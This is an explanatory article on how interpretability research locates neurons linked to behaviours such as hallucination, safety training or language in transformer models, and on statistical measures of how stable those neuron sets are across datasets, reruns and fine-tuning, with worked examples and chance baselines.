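# How stable are the neurons that interpretability methods find? Overlap across datasets, settings and fine-tuning

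## How neurons are located in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A common finding is that a small set of "neurons" in a language model is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers have published such sets for refusing harmful requests, recalling single facts, handling a particular language, and hallucinating (producing plausible but false statements). Others want to use these sets to monitor or edit models, which assumes that a set is a property of the model and not an accident of one analysis. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with new data, a new random seed or a later version of the model, and count how many of the same neurons it finds. Published overlaps range from almost none to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers select the neurons.

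### What a neuron is

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

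In most current open models the feed-forward part contains a gate. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) set out the formulas, and one variant, SwiGLU, is now standard: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among its users. For an incoming vector x, the layer computes

z = σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux), and then h = Dz.

G, U and D are matrices of learned weights. G and U each turn x into a longer vector, σ is a fixed curved function applied to each number separately, ⊙ multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry, and D returns the result to the original length. A neuron is one coordinate of z, and its value zⱼ on a given token is its activation. Neurons are named by layer and index, so L16, N4146 is neuron 4,146 of layer 16. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that appears often in this literature, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160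 in all.

The layer's output is a sum over neurons, h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … , where dⱼ is column j of D. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation zⱼ, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron contributed.

Some researchers define "neuron" differently. Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, count any column of either weight matrix in an ungated layer as a neuron, and others mean a coordinate of the token's vector. Percentages of "all neurons" from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

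A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Pre-training on a large body of text produces the base model. Developers then fine-tune it, usually first on examples of instructions with good responses and then on human preferences between responses, to produce the instruct model that people talk to. Fine-tuning changes the weights in G, U and D but doesn't normally add, remove or reorder neurons, so the instruct model's neurons have the same layer-and-index names as the base model's.

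### From examples to a set of neurons

Localisation, the procedure that picks out a set of neurons, follows the same three steps in nearly every paper. First, the researcher chooses an identification dataset, such as a collection of harmful and harmless requests. A scoring method then gives every neuron in the model a number for how strongly it relates to the behaviour being studied. Finally, a selection rule turns several hundred thousand scores into a set by applying a threshold, keeping the top k neurons, or using a penalty that forces most scores to zero. Each step involves choices that can change which neurons end up in the set.

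Early work used models that are small by present standards. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, in the 2018 model BERT. They found about four per fact, partly because they adjusted the selection rule until the average lay between two and five. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for neurons involved in tasks such as telling positive from negative reviews. They treated each neuron as a classifier that predicts "positive" whenever its activation exceeds its own average. They then ranked the neurons by how reliably they were right or wrong, since both are equally informative, and called the highest-ranked ones "skill neurons".

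Later work uses several kinds of score, some based only on activations. An activation contrast compares a neuron's activation between two conditions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran the versions of a model from before and after safety training on the same generated text. They took the root mean square of the difference in each neuron's activation and kept the 20,000 neurons that had changed most, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total depending on the model. A probe weight is the weight given to a neuron by a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the behaviour from all activations at once. Weight-times-activation scores multiply a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector dⱼ, because a neuron with a large activation and a tiny output vector has little effect downstream.

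Other scores measure how a neuron affects the model's output. The ablation effect is the change in the model's error when the neuron's activation is set to zero. Measuring it directly takes a separate run of the model for every neuron, which is a lot of computation for 348,160 neurons. Leng and Xiong therefore approximate it by multiplying the activation by the gradient (the rate at which the error changes as the activation changes), and keep the top 10% of neurons. The approximation is exact only if the error changes linearly as the activation goes to zero. Dai and colleagues use a version of gradient attribution that follows nonlinear changes more closely. They raise the activation from zero to its actual value in 20 small steps and add up the gradients of the probability of the right answer.

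That early work already showed how much the choice of score matters. With gradient attribution, two facts about different relations (a capital city and a birthplace, say) shared 0.09 knowledge neurons on average. When Dai and colleagues used the plain activation as the score instead, such pairs shared 1.92 on average, with the same model, the same facts and otherwise the same procedure, including the target of two to five neurons.

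### A worked example: hallucination neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons that indicate whether a model is hallucinating. It is a convenient example because several groups have since repeated or criticised the study.

Gao and colleagues built their identification dataset from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. The model answered each question ten times with random sampling. They kept only questions that the model got right all ten times, or got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer, until they had 1,000 of each. The filter removes lucky guesses and slips. GPT-4o then marked which tokens in each response contained the answer, as opposed to filler like "The answer is".

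The score builds on a measure called CETT, for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, had invented it for a different purpose, namely to find out how many weak neurons a computer can skip to save work. They added up the output vectors of all neurons below a size threshold and divided the length of that sum by the length of the layer's full output. Gao and colleagues apply the ratio to one neuron at a time:

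CETTⱼ = ‖zⱼdⱼ‖ / ‖h‖ = |zⱼ| · ‖dⱼ‖ / ‖h‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. This is a weight-times-activation score, normalised so that tokens and layers become comparable. It ignores whether the activation is positive or negative. It is also not quite a share of the output, although it resembles one: the neurons' vectors partly cancel each other, so the ratios in a layer add up to one or more.

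For every response, they averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens, which gives two vectors per response. They labelled the answer-token vector 1 if the response was wrong and 0 if it was correct, and labelled all the other-token vectors 0. (The paper's formula swaps the labels for right and wrong answers, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) This labelling should exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim or to language in general.

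A logistic regression, a standard linear probe, then learns to predict the label. It minimises its prediction error plus λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …), where θⱼ is the weight of neuron j. This extra term, the L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, for which a larger contribution predicts hallucination, are the "H-Neurons". Their number depends on λ. Gao and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the one with the highest sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's own TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed.

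The resulting sets make up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand of all neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the share is 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 neurons. To test these sets, Gao and colleagues sampled one new response per question, balanced the number of right and wrong responses, and compared the probe with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They trained only on TriviaQA and tested on TriviaQA, NQ-Open (general questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist (questions about invented things). The table gives accuracy in per cent, with random neurons first and H-Neurons second.

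| Model | Share of neurons (‰) | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 61.7 / 78.4 | 56.1 / 71.5 | 59.4 / 75.5 | 80.9 / 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 61.1 / 81.0 | 56.8 / 71.3 | 52.8 / 69.5 | 57.4 / 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 62.0 / 76.9 | 59.7 / 70.7 | 56.0 / 71.0 | 56.9 / 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 65.2 / 83.6 | 58.5 / 68.6 | 61.8 / 72.0 | 58.2 / 95.9 |
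| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 56.1 / 70.1 | 53.0 / 63.3 | 52.9 / 66.0 | 50.6 / 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 68.4 / 82.7 | 58.9 / 67.2 | 66.9 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 96.7 |

On TriviaQA, probes using H-Neurons score 14 to 20 points higher than probes using random neurons. The advantage is somewhat smaller on the two other sets of real questions. The only exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, where H-Neurons score below the random set. Gao and colleagues then scaled the neurons' activations up and down and tested the same probes in base models.

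So these 35 neurons carry information about hallucination that a random set of 35 mostly lacks. But the comparison with random neurons can't rule out that an entirely different selection of 35 would have done just as well.

### Why several sets can do the same job

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of neurons matters for detecting hallucinations as the set grows. They gave medical questions to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and read the activations of a single layer just before each model began its answer. The best-ranked neurons clearly outperformed random neurons from the same layer only in sets of fewer than about 50, and by about 300 the random neurons had caught up. In BioMistral-7B, 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.807, against 0.808 for the selected neurons and 0.769 for the whole layer. (AUROC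 is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one; guessing gives 0.5.) These results mean that the signal is spread across many neurons, which is consistent with the H-Neurons result because a set of 35 neurons is well within the range where selection helps.

A probe trained with an L1 penalty can select different neurons on different training samples, partly because neurons are correlated, meaning that they rise and fall together over the same inputs. Suppose that neurons A and B always make identical contributions. As long as neither weight is negative, the probe's predictions and the penalty depend only on the sum of the two weights, so both stay the same whether the weight is all on A, all on B, or split between them. Correlated neurons in a real model are only nearly identical, and small quirks of the training sample determine which one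 the probe selects. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is smallest when the weight is split evenly, so it would tend to keep both.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked for such doubles. They ran a slightly stricter version of the H-Neurons procedure on Gemma 3 4B with three question sets. Of the 22 neurons selected, 19 had at least one potential stand-in, an unselected neuron with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. The paper gives no figure for randomly chosen neurons, so it's unclear whether H-Neurons are unusual in this. Cavus and colleagues conclude that detecting a behaviour and locating it need separate evidence. A probe can detect a behaviour very well from neurons that are only arbitrary picks from larger correlated groups.

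The other reason is superposition. A network may need to represent far more features (properties of the input, such as "this is French" or "this is a question about medicine") than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between them. Features stored this way can't each line up with a single neuron. Instead, one feature spreads over several neurons, and one neuron helps represent several unrelated features (polysemanticity).

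When a feature is spread thinly across many neurons, their scores are nearly tied, so two analyses of the same behaviour may cut the ranking at different places and return different sets. A neuron that is involved in several features can also appear in the sets for unrelated behaviours.

Researchers don't yet know how serious a problem superposition is in full-sized models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. They also report that neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to undo superposition. Newer studies, such as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), still use single neurons as a unit of analysis.

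### What it means to find the same neuron again

Comparing neurons by index works only between models in the same line of descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If the rows of G and U in a feed-forward layer and the columns of D are all shuffled in the same way, every neuron gets a new index but the layer's output doesn't change. Neither the random starting weights nor the usual training algorithms favour any particular order. N4146 in one model is therefore no more related to N4146 in an independently trained model than to any other neuron in the same layer of that model.

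Neurons keep their order when a model is fine-tuned. Zhu and colleagues paired each neuron of one model with its closest counterpart in another and tested whether the paired indices agreed. Between Llama 2 7B and its fine-tuned descendants, they agreed so strongly that the p-value was too small to store as a 64-bit number. This was true even for Llemma, which was trained on another 750 billion tokens. Two OLMo models with the same architecture and training data, but different starting weights and data order, showed no agreement beyond chance.

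A neuron may function differently after fine-tuning even if its index stays the same. Chen and colleagues therefore used a fine-tuning method that only rescales activations and leaves the underlying weights unchanged, so that each neuron would keep its meaning.

"Stable" can mean different things. The strictest sense is *same indices*, where two analyses return largely the same neurons, identified by layer and index. Overlap ratios measure this.

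A second sense is *same ranking*, where two analyses put all neurons in a similar order. Wang and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation and found that tasks of the same type, such as two sentiment datasets, produced more similar rankings of a model's neurons than tasks of different types. Two rankings can agree well overall and still disagree about the top 0.01%, because the correlation depends mostly on the many neurons in the middle, while selection uses only those at the top.

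The loosest sense is *same function*: the neurons respond to the same inputs or have the same effect. Because neurons can be correlated, two sets may well share a function without sharing indices, and this is the only sense that applies between independently trained models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed and found that 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through training and found that more than 80% of those that qualified at one checkpoint still did at the next. The share that qualifies depends heavily on the cut-off for the correlation, which is measured after subtracting a baseline from randomly rotated activations. At the last checkpoint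 they examined, 11.3% of neurons qualified with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

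## How overlap between neuron sets is measured and compared with chance

Papers usually report the overlap between the neurons found by two analyses as a single number between 0 and 1. The formulas vary, and the same two sets can score 0.4 under one and 0.7 under another. The number is also hard to interpret without knowing what two random sets would score, which depends on how large the sets are and how the method picks neurons.

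### Formulas for two sets

Take a toy model with ten neurons, numbered 1 to 10. One analysis ranks them from most to least relevant as 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6. A second analysis, on new data, ranks them 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5. Both rankings come from Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, where they order the input variables of a classifier. Suppose that the first analysis keeps its top four neurons, A = {9, 7, 2, 1}, and the second keeps its top three, B = {3, 7, 9}. The two sets share neurons 7 and 9. With a and b for the sizes of the sets and s for the number of shared neurons, the common measures are:

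| Measure | Formula | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared count | s | 2 |
| Directional overlap, relative to A | s / a | 0.50 |
| Directional overlap, relative to B | s / b | 0.67 |
| Overlap coefficient | s / (size of the smaller set) | 0.67 |
| Dice | 2s / (a + b) | 0.57 |
| Jaccard, or intersection over union (IoU) | s / (a + b − s) | 0.40 |

Dice and Jaccard always rank pairs of sets in the same order, because Dice = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. Dice is larger except when both are 0 or both are 1. When the two sets have the same size, directional overlap, the overlap coefficient and Dice are equal. Two top-100 lists that share 80 neurons therefore have an overlap of 80% by these three measures, but a Jaccard similarity of 0.67.

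The measures can differ more when the sets are unequal in size. If the first analysis keeps its top eight neurons instead of four, A contains all of B. The overlap coefficient then rises from 0.67 to 1, while Jaccard falls from 0.40 to 0.38. Jaccard cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one, so it is at most 0.1 for sets of 100 and 1,000 neurons, even if the larger set contains the smaller.

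Directional overlap gives two values for each pair of neuron sets, depending on which set's size is the denominator. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron and divide the number of neurons shared by two languages by the size of one language's set. English overlapped little with the other languages, which they read as a sign that English has a predominant number of neurons of its own. Whether that follows depends on which language's set is the denominator. A large English set lowers the ratio if it is the denominator, but makes a high ratio more likely if the other language's set is.

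Rank measures avoid the cut-off by comparing whole rankings. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)), where d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks and N is the number of neurons. For the toy rankings, the squared differences add up to 62, which gives a correlation of 0.62. The sum weights every rank equally.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the rankings. It takes the share of neurons that the two lists have in common at depth 1, depth 2 and so on, and averages these shares with weights that are multiplied by p at each step, where p is less than 1. The toy rankings have different neurons in first place, share one of the top two, and share two of the top three. With p = 0.5, which puts three quarters of the weight on the first two depths, the result is 0.29. With p = 0.9 it is 0.75. For a set of about 35 neurons, a researcher would need p near 0.97, because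 the average depth under these weights is 1 / (1 − p). Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2020), in *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection*, offer an alternative that works for full rankings, partial rankings and plain sets. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart probability distributions are, and can also give more weight to disagreements at the top.

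### Several sets, several layers

With more than two sets, a researcher can average the Jaccard similarities of all pairs, or divide the number of neurons found in every set by the number found in at least one. The second figure, the many-set IoU, is nearly always lower than the average. Suppose a third analysis of the toy model selects C = {2, 3, 7}. The three pairs have Jaccard similarities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50, an average of 0.43. But only neuron 7 is in all three sets, and five neurons are in at least one, so the three-set IoU is 0.20.

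The gap between pairwise Jaccard similarity and the IoU of all the sets widens as the number of sets grows. Suppose ten sets of 100 neurons all contain the same 80, and the other 20 are different in each set. Any two sets share 80 neurons out of 120, a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, but the ten-set IoU is 80 / (80 + 10 × 20) = 0.29. With a hundred such sets, the pairwise similarity would still be 0.67, but the IoU would fall to 0.04 because each new set adds 20 neurons to the denominator and none to the numerator.

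The same pairwise average can occur with a very different many-set IoU. Suppose there is no fixed core, and each of 100 relevant neurons independently has an 80% chance of appearing in each set. Two sets then share about 64 of the 96 neurons in their union, so their IoU is again 0.67. A neuron appears in all ten sets with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, so the ten-set IoU is about 0.11 instead of 0.29. A reader who has both figures can tell whether a core exists.

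*Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a third formula to compare the neurons that are active when a model reads the same question in several languages. It multiplies the number of neurons common to all sets by the number of sets, then divides by the sum of the set sizes. For two sets, this is Dice. For A, B and C, it gives 3 × 1 / 10 = 0.30. In the example with a fixed core of 80, it stays at 0.80 however many sets there are, so it describes such a core better than the many-set IoU does.

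Averaging over layers also changes the figure. Two sets might each have 90 neurons in one layer, with 80 shared, and 10 neurons in another layer, with none shared. Pooling all neurons gives a Jaccard similarity of 80 / 120 = 0.67. Computing it layer by layer gives 0.80 and 0, an average of 0.40, because the ten neurons in the second layer count as much as the ninety in the first. A layer in which neither set has any neurons gives 0 / 0, and the researcher has to decide whether to skip it. Empty layers are bound to be common when a set has 35 neurons and the model has 34 layers.

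### How much overlap chance produces

If B consists of b neurons chosen at random from N, each of the a neurons in A has a b / N probability of also being in B. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore a × b / N. In the toy model this is 4 × 3 / 10 = 1.2, which is more than half of the two neurons actually shared.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared overlap with chance for multilingual BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a token's vector in one layer, and they listed the 100 most relevant to each grammatical property, such as number (singular or plural). Two random lists of 100 share 100 × 100 / 768 ≈ 13 neurons on average, and three share 100³ / 768² ≈ 1.7. With one ranking method, the Spanish and French lists for number shared 70. Some other pairs shared fewer than 13, which is less than the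 average overlap expected by chance.

When both sets contain the same fraction f of all neurons, chance Dice is f and chance Jaccard is about f / (2 − f). For the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, that means:

| Share selected | Neurons in each set | Shared by chance | Chance Dice | Chance Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 35 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1% | 348 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
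| 1% | 3,482 | 35 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 17,408 | 870 | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 34,816 | 3,482 | 0.10 | 0.053 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.05 is a thousand times the chance level for sets the size of the H-Neurons, but no higher than chance for sets that contain the top 10% of neurons.

Without a comparison with chance, a result can be described wrongly. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports the IoU between sets that each contain the top 2% of neurons for one language or school subject, in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For languages, the highest value is 0.0029 and most are below 0.001, which the paper calls near-zero overlap. But two random 2% sets would score about 0.010, so the language sets overlap less than chance would predict. Selecting neurons with a score that is high when they are active in one language and quiet in the others would produce this pattern. The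 paper describes biomedicine and elementary science, at 0.0115 to 0.0162, as a modest exception. They are the only pair that reliably reaches the chance level, and they exceed it by no more than about 60%.

The hypergeometric test turns the comparison into a probability. If B is a random draw, the probability of sharing exactly s neurons is

P(s) = C(a, s) · C(N − a, b − s) / C(N, b),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items out of n. Adding this up for the observed s and everything above it gives the p-value. For A and B in the toy model, the probability of sharing two or more neurons is 40 / 120, or one in three, so their overlap is no evidence of anything.

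However, a tiny p-value doesn't imply a large overlap. Cavus and colleagues selected hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B separately for each question set, and found that a set of ten and a set of four had one neuron in common. The overlap expected by chance is 10 × 4 / 348,160, or about 0.0001 neurons, and when the expectation is that small, the p-value is almost equal to it. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the shared neuron. Yet the Jaccard similarity is only 1 / 13 = 0.077, because twelve of the thirteen neurons appear in just one of the sets. Two sets of equal size in this model have an expected overlap below one neuron if each contains fewer than about 590 neurons (the square root of 348,160). For sets much smaller than that, a single shared neuron is enough to make the test significant.

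Very large sets have the same problem for a different reason. Two random sets of 34,816 neurons share 3,482 on average, with a standard deviation of only 53. If two real sets shared 3,600, the p-value would be about 0.01, but the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.055, compared with 0.053 for random sets.

### Indices that subtract chance

Statisticians met this problem in feature selection long before anyone looked for neurons in language models. Feature selection means choosing which input variables a model should use, such as which of several thousand genes predict a disease, and the selection often changes when the data change slightly. *Stability of feature selection algorithms* (Kalousis, Prados and Hilario, 2006) noted that researchers had studied the stability of learning algorithms extensively but had hardly studied the stability of feature selection. The paper also introduced Jaccard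 similarity to this literature.

Kuncheva showed why Jaccard is a poor choice for comparing selections of different sizes. For ten random rankings, the average Jaccard similarity climbs steadily as the selection grows, although the rankings have nothing in common. Kuncheva's index removes this effect:

(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected) = (s − k²/N) / (k − k²/N),

where k is the size of both sets. It is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. If both toy analyses keep their top three neurons, they share two, and the index is (2 − 0.9) / (3 − 0.9) = 0.52. For the 70 neurons shared by Spanish and French in multilingual BERT it is (70 − 13) / (100 − 13) = 0.66. With more than two selections, Kuncheva averages the index over all pairs.

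The index works only for sets of equal size, which rules out methods in which a penalty determines how many neurons are kept. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, removed this restriction. They proposed that a stability measure should work for sets of any size, fall whenever the choice of features varies more, have fixed upper and lower bounds, reach its maximum exactly when all sets are identical, and have a constant expected value for random selections. None of the 15 published measures they checked met all five requirements. Jaccard and Dice fail only the last requirement.

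Their own measure looks at each neuron separately. If M analyses each select a set, let pⱼ be the fraction of analyses that select neuron j, and let k̄ be the average size of the sets. The choice of neuron j then varies by vⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · M / (M − 1), which is zero if every analysis makes the same decision about it. The measure is

Φ = 1 − (average of vⱼ over all neurons) / ((k̄/N)(1 − k̄/N)),

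where the denominator is the variation that random sets of the same sizes would show. For the three toy sets, neuron 7 is always in and five neurons are always out, so they contribute nothing. The other four each contribute 1/3, which makes the average 0.133. Random sets would have given 0.222, so Φ = 1 − 0.133 / 0.222 = 0.40.

For sets of constant size, Φ equals Kuncheva's index. It also equals Fleiss' kappa, an established measure of how much several doctors agree when they sort the same patients into categories. Here each analysis corresponds to a doctor, and each neuron to a patient who is sorted into "selected" or "not selected". Nogueira and colleagues used this link to derive confidence intervals and a test for whether one method is more stable than another. Papers on neurons could use both.

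They also borrowed the verbal scale used with kappa, in which agreement below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.75 is intermediate to good, and above 0.75 is excellent. These limits are conventions, and other researchers use different ones. Cavus and colleagues flag a concern when the average Jaccard similarity between reruns falls below 0.7, a threshold they describe as an empirical guideline. For small sets of equal size, Φ is almost identical to Dice, so a Jaccard similarity of 0.7 corresponds to a Φ of about 0.82. A method that produces such sets with a Φ between 0.75 and about 0.82 would therefore be "excellent" on the kappa scale but a cause for concern under the Jaccard guideline.

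### Stricter comparisons

All of these corrections assume that an uninformative analysis would be equally likely to pick any neuron. Real methods are biased towards certain neurons for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study, and two analyses that share a bias will overlap more than the formula a × b / N predicts.

One such preference is for certain layers. Chance overlap then has to be computed within each layer and added up. If two sets of 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B both lie in the same layer of 10,240 neurons, they share 0.12 neurons by chance on average, which is 34 times the 0.004 expected across the full pool of 348,160. Cavus and colleagues drew random neurons with the same number per layer when they tested the effect of switching neurons off, but their overlap test used the full pool.

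A method may also favour neurons that are active on almost any text, because scores that grow with the size of the activation tend to rank such neurons near the top whatever the topic. If a method in effect chose only among the most active 5% of neurons, two otherwise random sets of 1,000 would share 57 neurons instead of 3. A researcher can check for this by replacing each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer that has a similar average activation, and measuring the overlap between the replacement sets. This comparison can be too strict, since a neuron may be highly active because it is involved in the behaviour.

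Comparing overlaps with one another avoids having to model these preferences. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models and 46 tasks, grouped into domains. For each task it takes the top 0.1% of the neurons that support the correct answer (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) and computes the Jaccard similarity for every pair of tasks. The test statistic is the average overlap within domains minus the average overlap across domains. The paper shuffles the domain labels 10,000 times and recomputes this difference each time to see how large it could be by chance. Neurons that are active on every task raise both averages alike, so they can't produce a difference. The paper also computes rank correlations between the overlap tables of different models. These can show whether independently trained models group tasks in the same way, even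 though their neurons have no common numbering.

Another useful check is to compare the neurons found on ordinary text with those found on deliberately damaged text. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) does this for neurons linked to a language by shuffling the words, and reports that the overlap remains high in every model and setting it examined. The paper rightly treats this as evidence that the neurons are stable, but the result also limits what overlap can show about them. If scrambled French leads to largely the same set as ordinary French, finding that set again in a new sample of French is no evidence about whether the neurons encode grammar.

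In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) ran the same analysis on two trained models and on copies of their architectures with random weights. The models were a vision transformer, which classifies images, and the language model Mistral 7B. They scored neurons by comparing their average absolute activation on one category of data with their activation on general data. The categories were 20 groups of images for the vision transformer and a range of text collections, such as medical abstracts and computer code, for Mistral. For each category, they selected just enough top-ranked neurons that removing them lowered the model's accuracy by a target amount. They then measured directional overlap between categories.

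Categories that overlapped strongly in the trained models tended to do so in the random models too. Pochinkov and colleagues describe this degree of agreement as surprising. Training reduced most of the extreme overlaps, roughly in proportion to how unlike the categories were, and raised some low overlaps between similar categories, such as two groups of vehicles. In Mistral, overlaps generally fell, but related collections such as medical abstracts and medical articles kept or increased theirs.

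A likely reason is that random weights still turn similar inputs into similar activations. Two collections of medical text share many words, so they will activate many of the same neurons even in an untrained network. If so, part of the overlap between related datasets comes from the data, and only the difference in overlap between the trained and untrained models reflects learning.

The study is a weak basis for estimating how large that part is, because it used one random seed per model and the comparison is mostly visual. Set sizes also varied a lot, at 12.5 ± 6.0% of neurons (mean ± spread) in the vision model and 3.4 ± 2.6% in Mistral. The chance level of directional overlap equals the share of neurons in the other set, so in the vision model it could easily be 7% for one category and 18% for another. These differences in chance level alone may produce some of the shared pattern. The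 result also doesn't mean that the trained and random models contain the same neurons, because the neuron numbers in a fresh random network don't correspond to those in a trained one.

### A worked case: neurons that detect AI-written text

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) is one of the few papers that report the overlap between datasets along with both the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between reruns. Blicharz and Grunwald looked for neurons in BERT that help a probe distinguish human writing from the output of six language models (GPT-4, GPT-2, MPT, Mistral, LLaMA and Cohere). Their "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that BERT computes for a special token at the start of each text, rather than feed-forward neurons. There are 768 in each of 12 layers, or 9,216 in all.

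For each of the six models, a probe with an L1 penalty was trained 15 times using 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans, once for each combination of five data splits and three random seeds. A neuron entered the model's "stable set" if at least 12 of the 15 probes selected it. The stable sets contain 45 to 62 neurons each.

The Jaccard similarity between the stable sets for two different models averages 0.073. Random sets of these sizes would score about 0.003, so the overlap is roughly 24 times the chance level. It is still small in absolute terms, since two sets of 55 neurons with a similarity of 0.073 share only seven or eight. The ratio is hard to compare between studies because its maximum, reached when the sets are identical, depends on set size. Here the maximum is more than 300, but if the sets contained 10% of all neurons, it would be 19, which is lower than the 24 found here.

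Two base models, or two instruction-tuned models, overlap more than a mixed pair does, a difference the average obscures. The sets from GPT-2 and MPT, the two base models, share 12 neurons, a Jaccard similarity of 0.12. Pairs among the four instruction-tuned models score between 0.08 and 0.24. Mixed pairs score at most 0.05, and three of them share no neurons.

Blicharz and Grunwald compare only with uniform random sets, but their layer counts allow a rough version of the stricter test. For the instruction-tuned models, 30% to 36% of the stable neurons are in layer 12. If two sets each have a third of their neurons in one of twelve layers and the rest spread evenly across the others, chance overlap rises by a factor of about 1.8, to a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.005. That is still far below the observed 0.08 to 0.24, so the shared concentration in the last layer explains little of the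 agreement. Seventeen neurons appear in at least three of the six stable sets, compared with an expected 0.04 under uniform random selection.

Despite the low overlap, the sets transfer well. When Blicharz and Grunwald chose neurons using all but one family of models, a probe restricted to those 91 to 125 neurons detected text from the excluded family with 76% to 94% accuracy. That is 86% to 94% of the accuracy of a probe that used all 9,216 neurons. Replacing the selected neurons with their average values lowered the accuracy of a full probe by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six models, and by 1.06 points for Cohere. The information is therefore available from many neurons, and each L1 probe picks up a small part of it.

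They also copied the selected neurons' values from AI-written texts into the data for human texts. This changed the full probe's classification of 1% to 8% of the texts, at least ten times as often as copying the values of the same number of random neurons. Because the copied values go straight into the probe, the test shows which neurons the probe relies on, but not what BERT does with them.

### Between chance and repetition

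Chance gives a lower reference point for an observed overlap. Perfect agreement is usually the wrong upper one, because few methods agree perfectly even with themselves when someone reruns them on new data of the same kind. If two reruns on trivia questions share half their neurons, a set from medical questions can't be expected to share more. Replacing the maximum in Kuncheva's formula with the repeat overlap gives a more useful scale:

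position = (observed − chance) / (repeat − chance).

A value of 0 means that the neuron sets from two datasets overlap no more than random sets, and a value of 1 means that changing the dataset makes no more difference than drawing a new sample from the same one. The scale also partly accounts for correlated neurons, because picking arbitrarily among them lowers both the observed overlap and the overlap between sets from repeat samples of one dataset.

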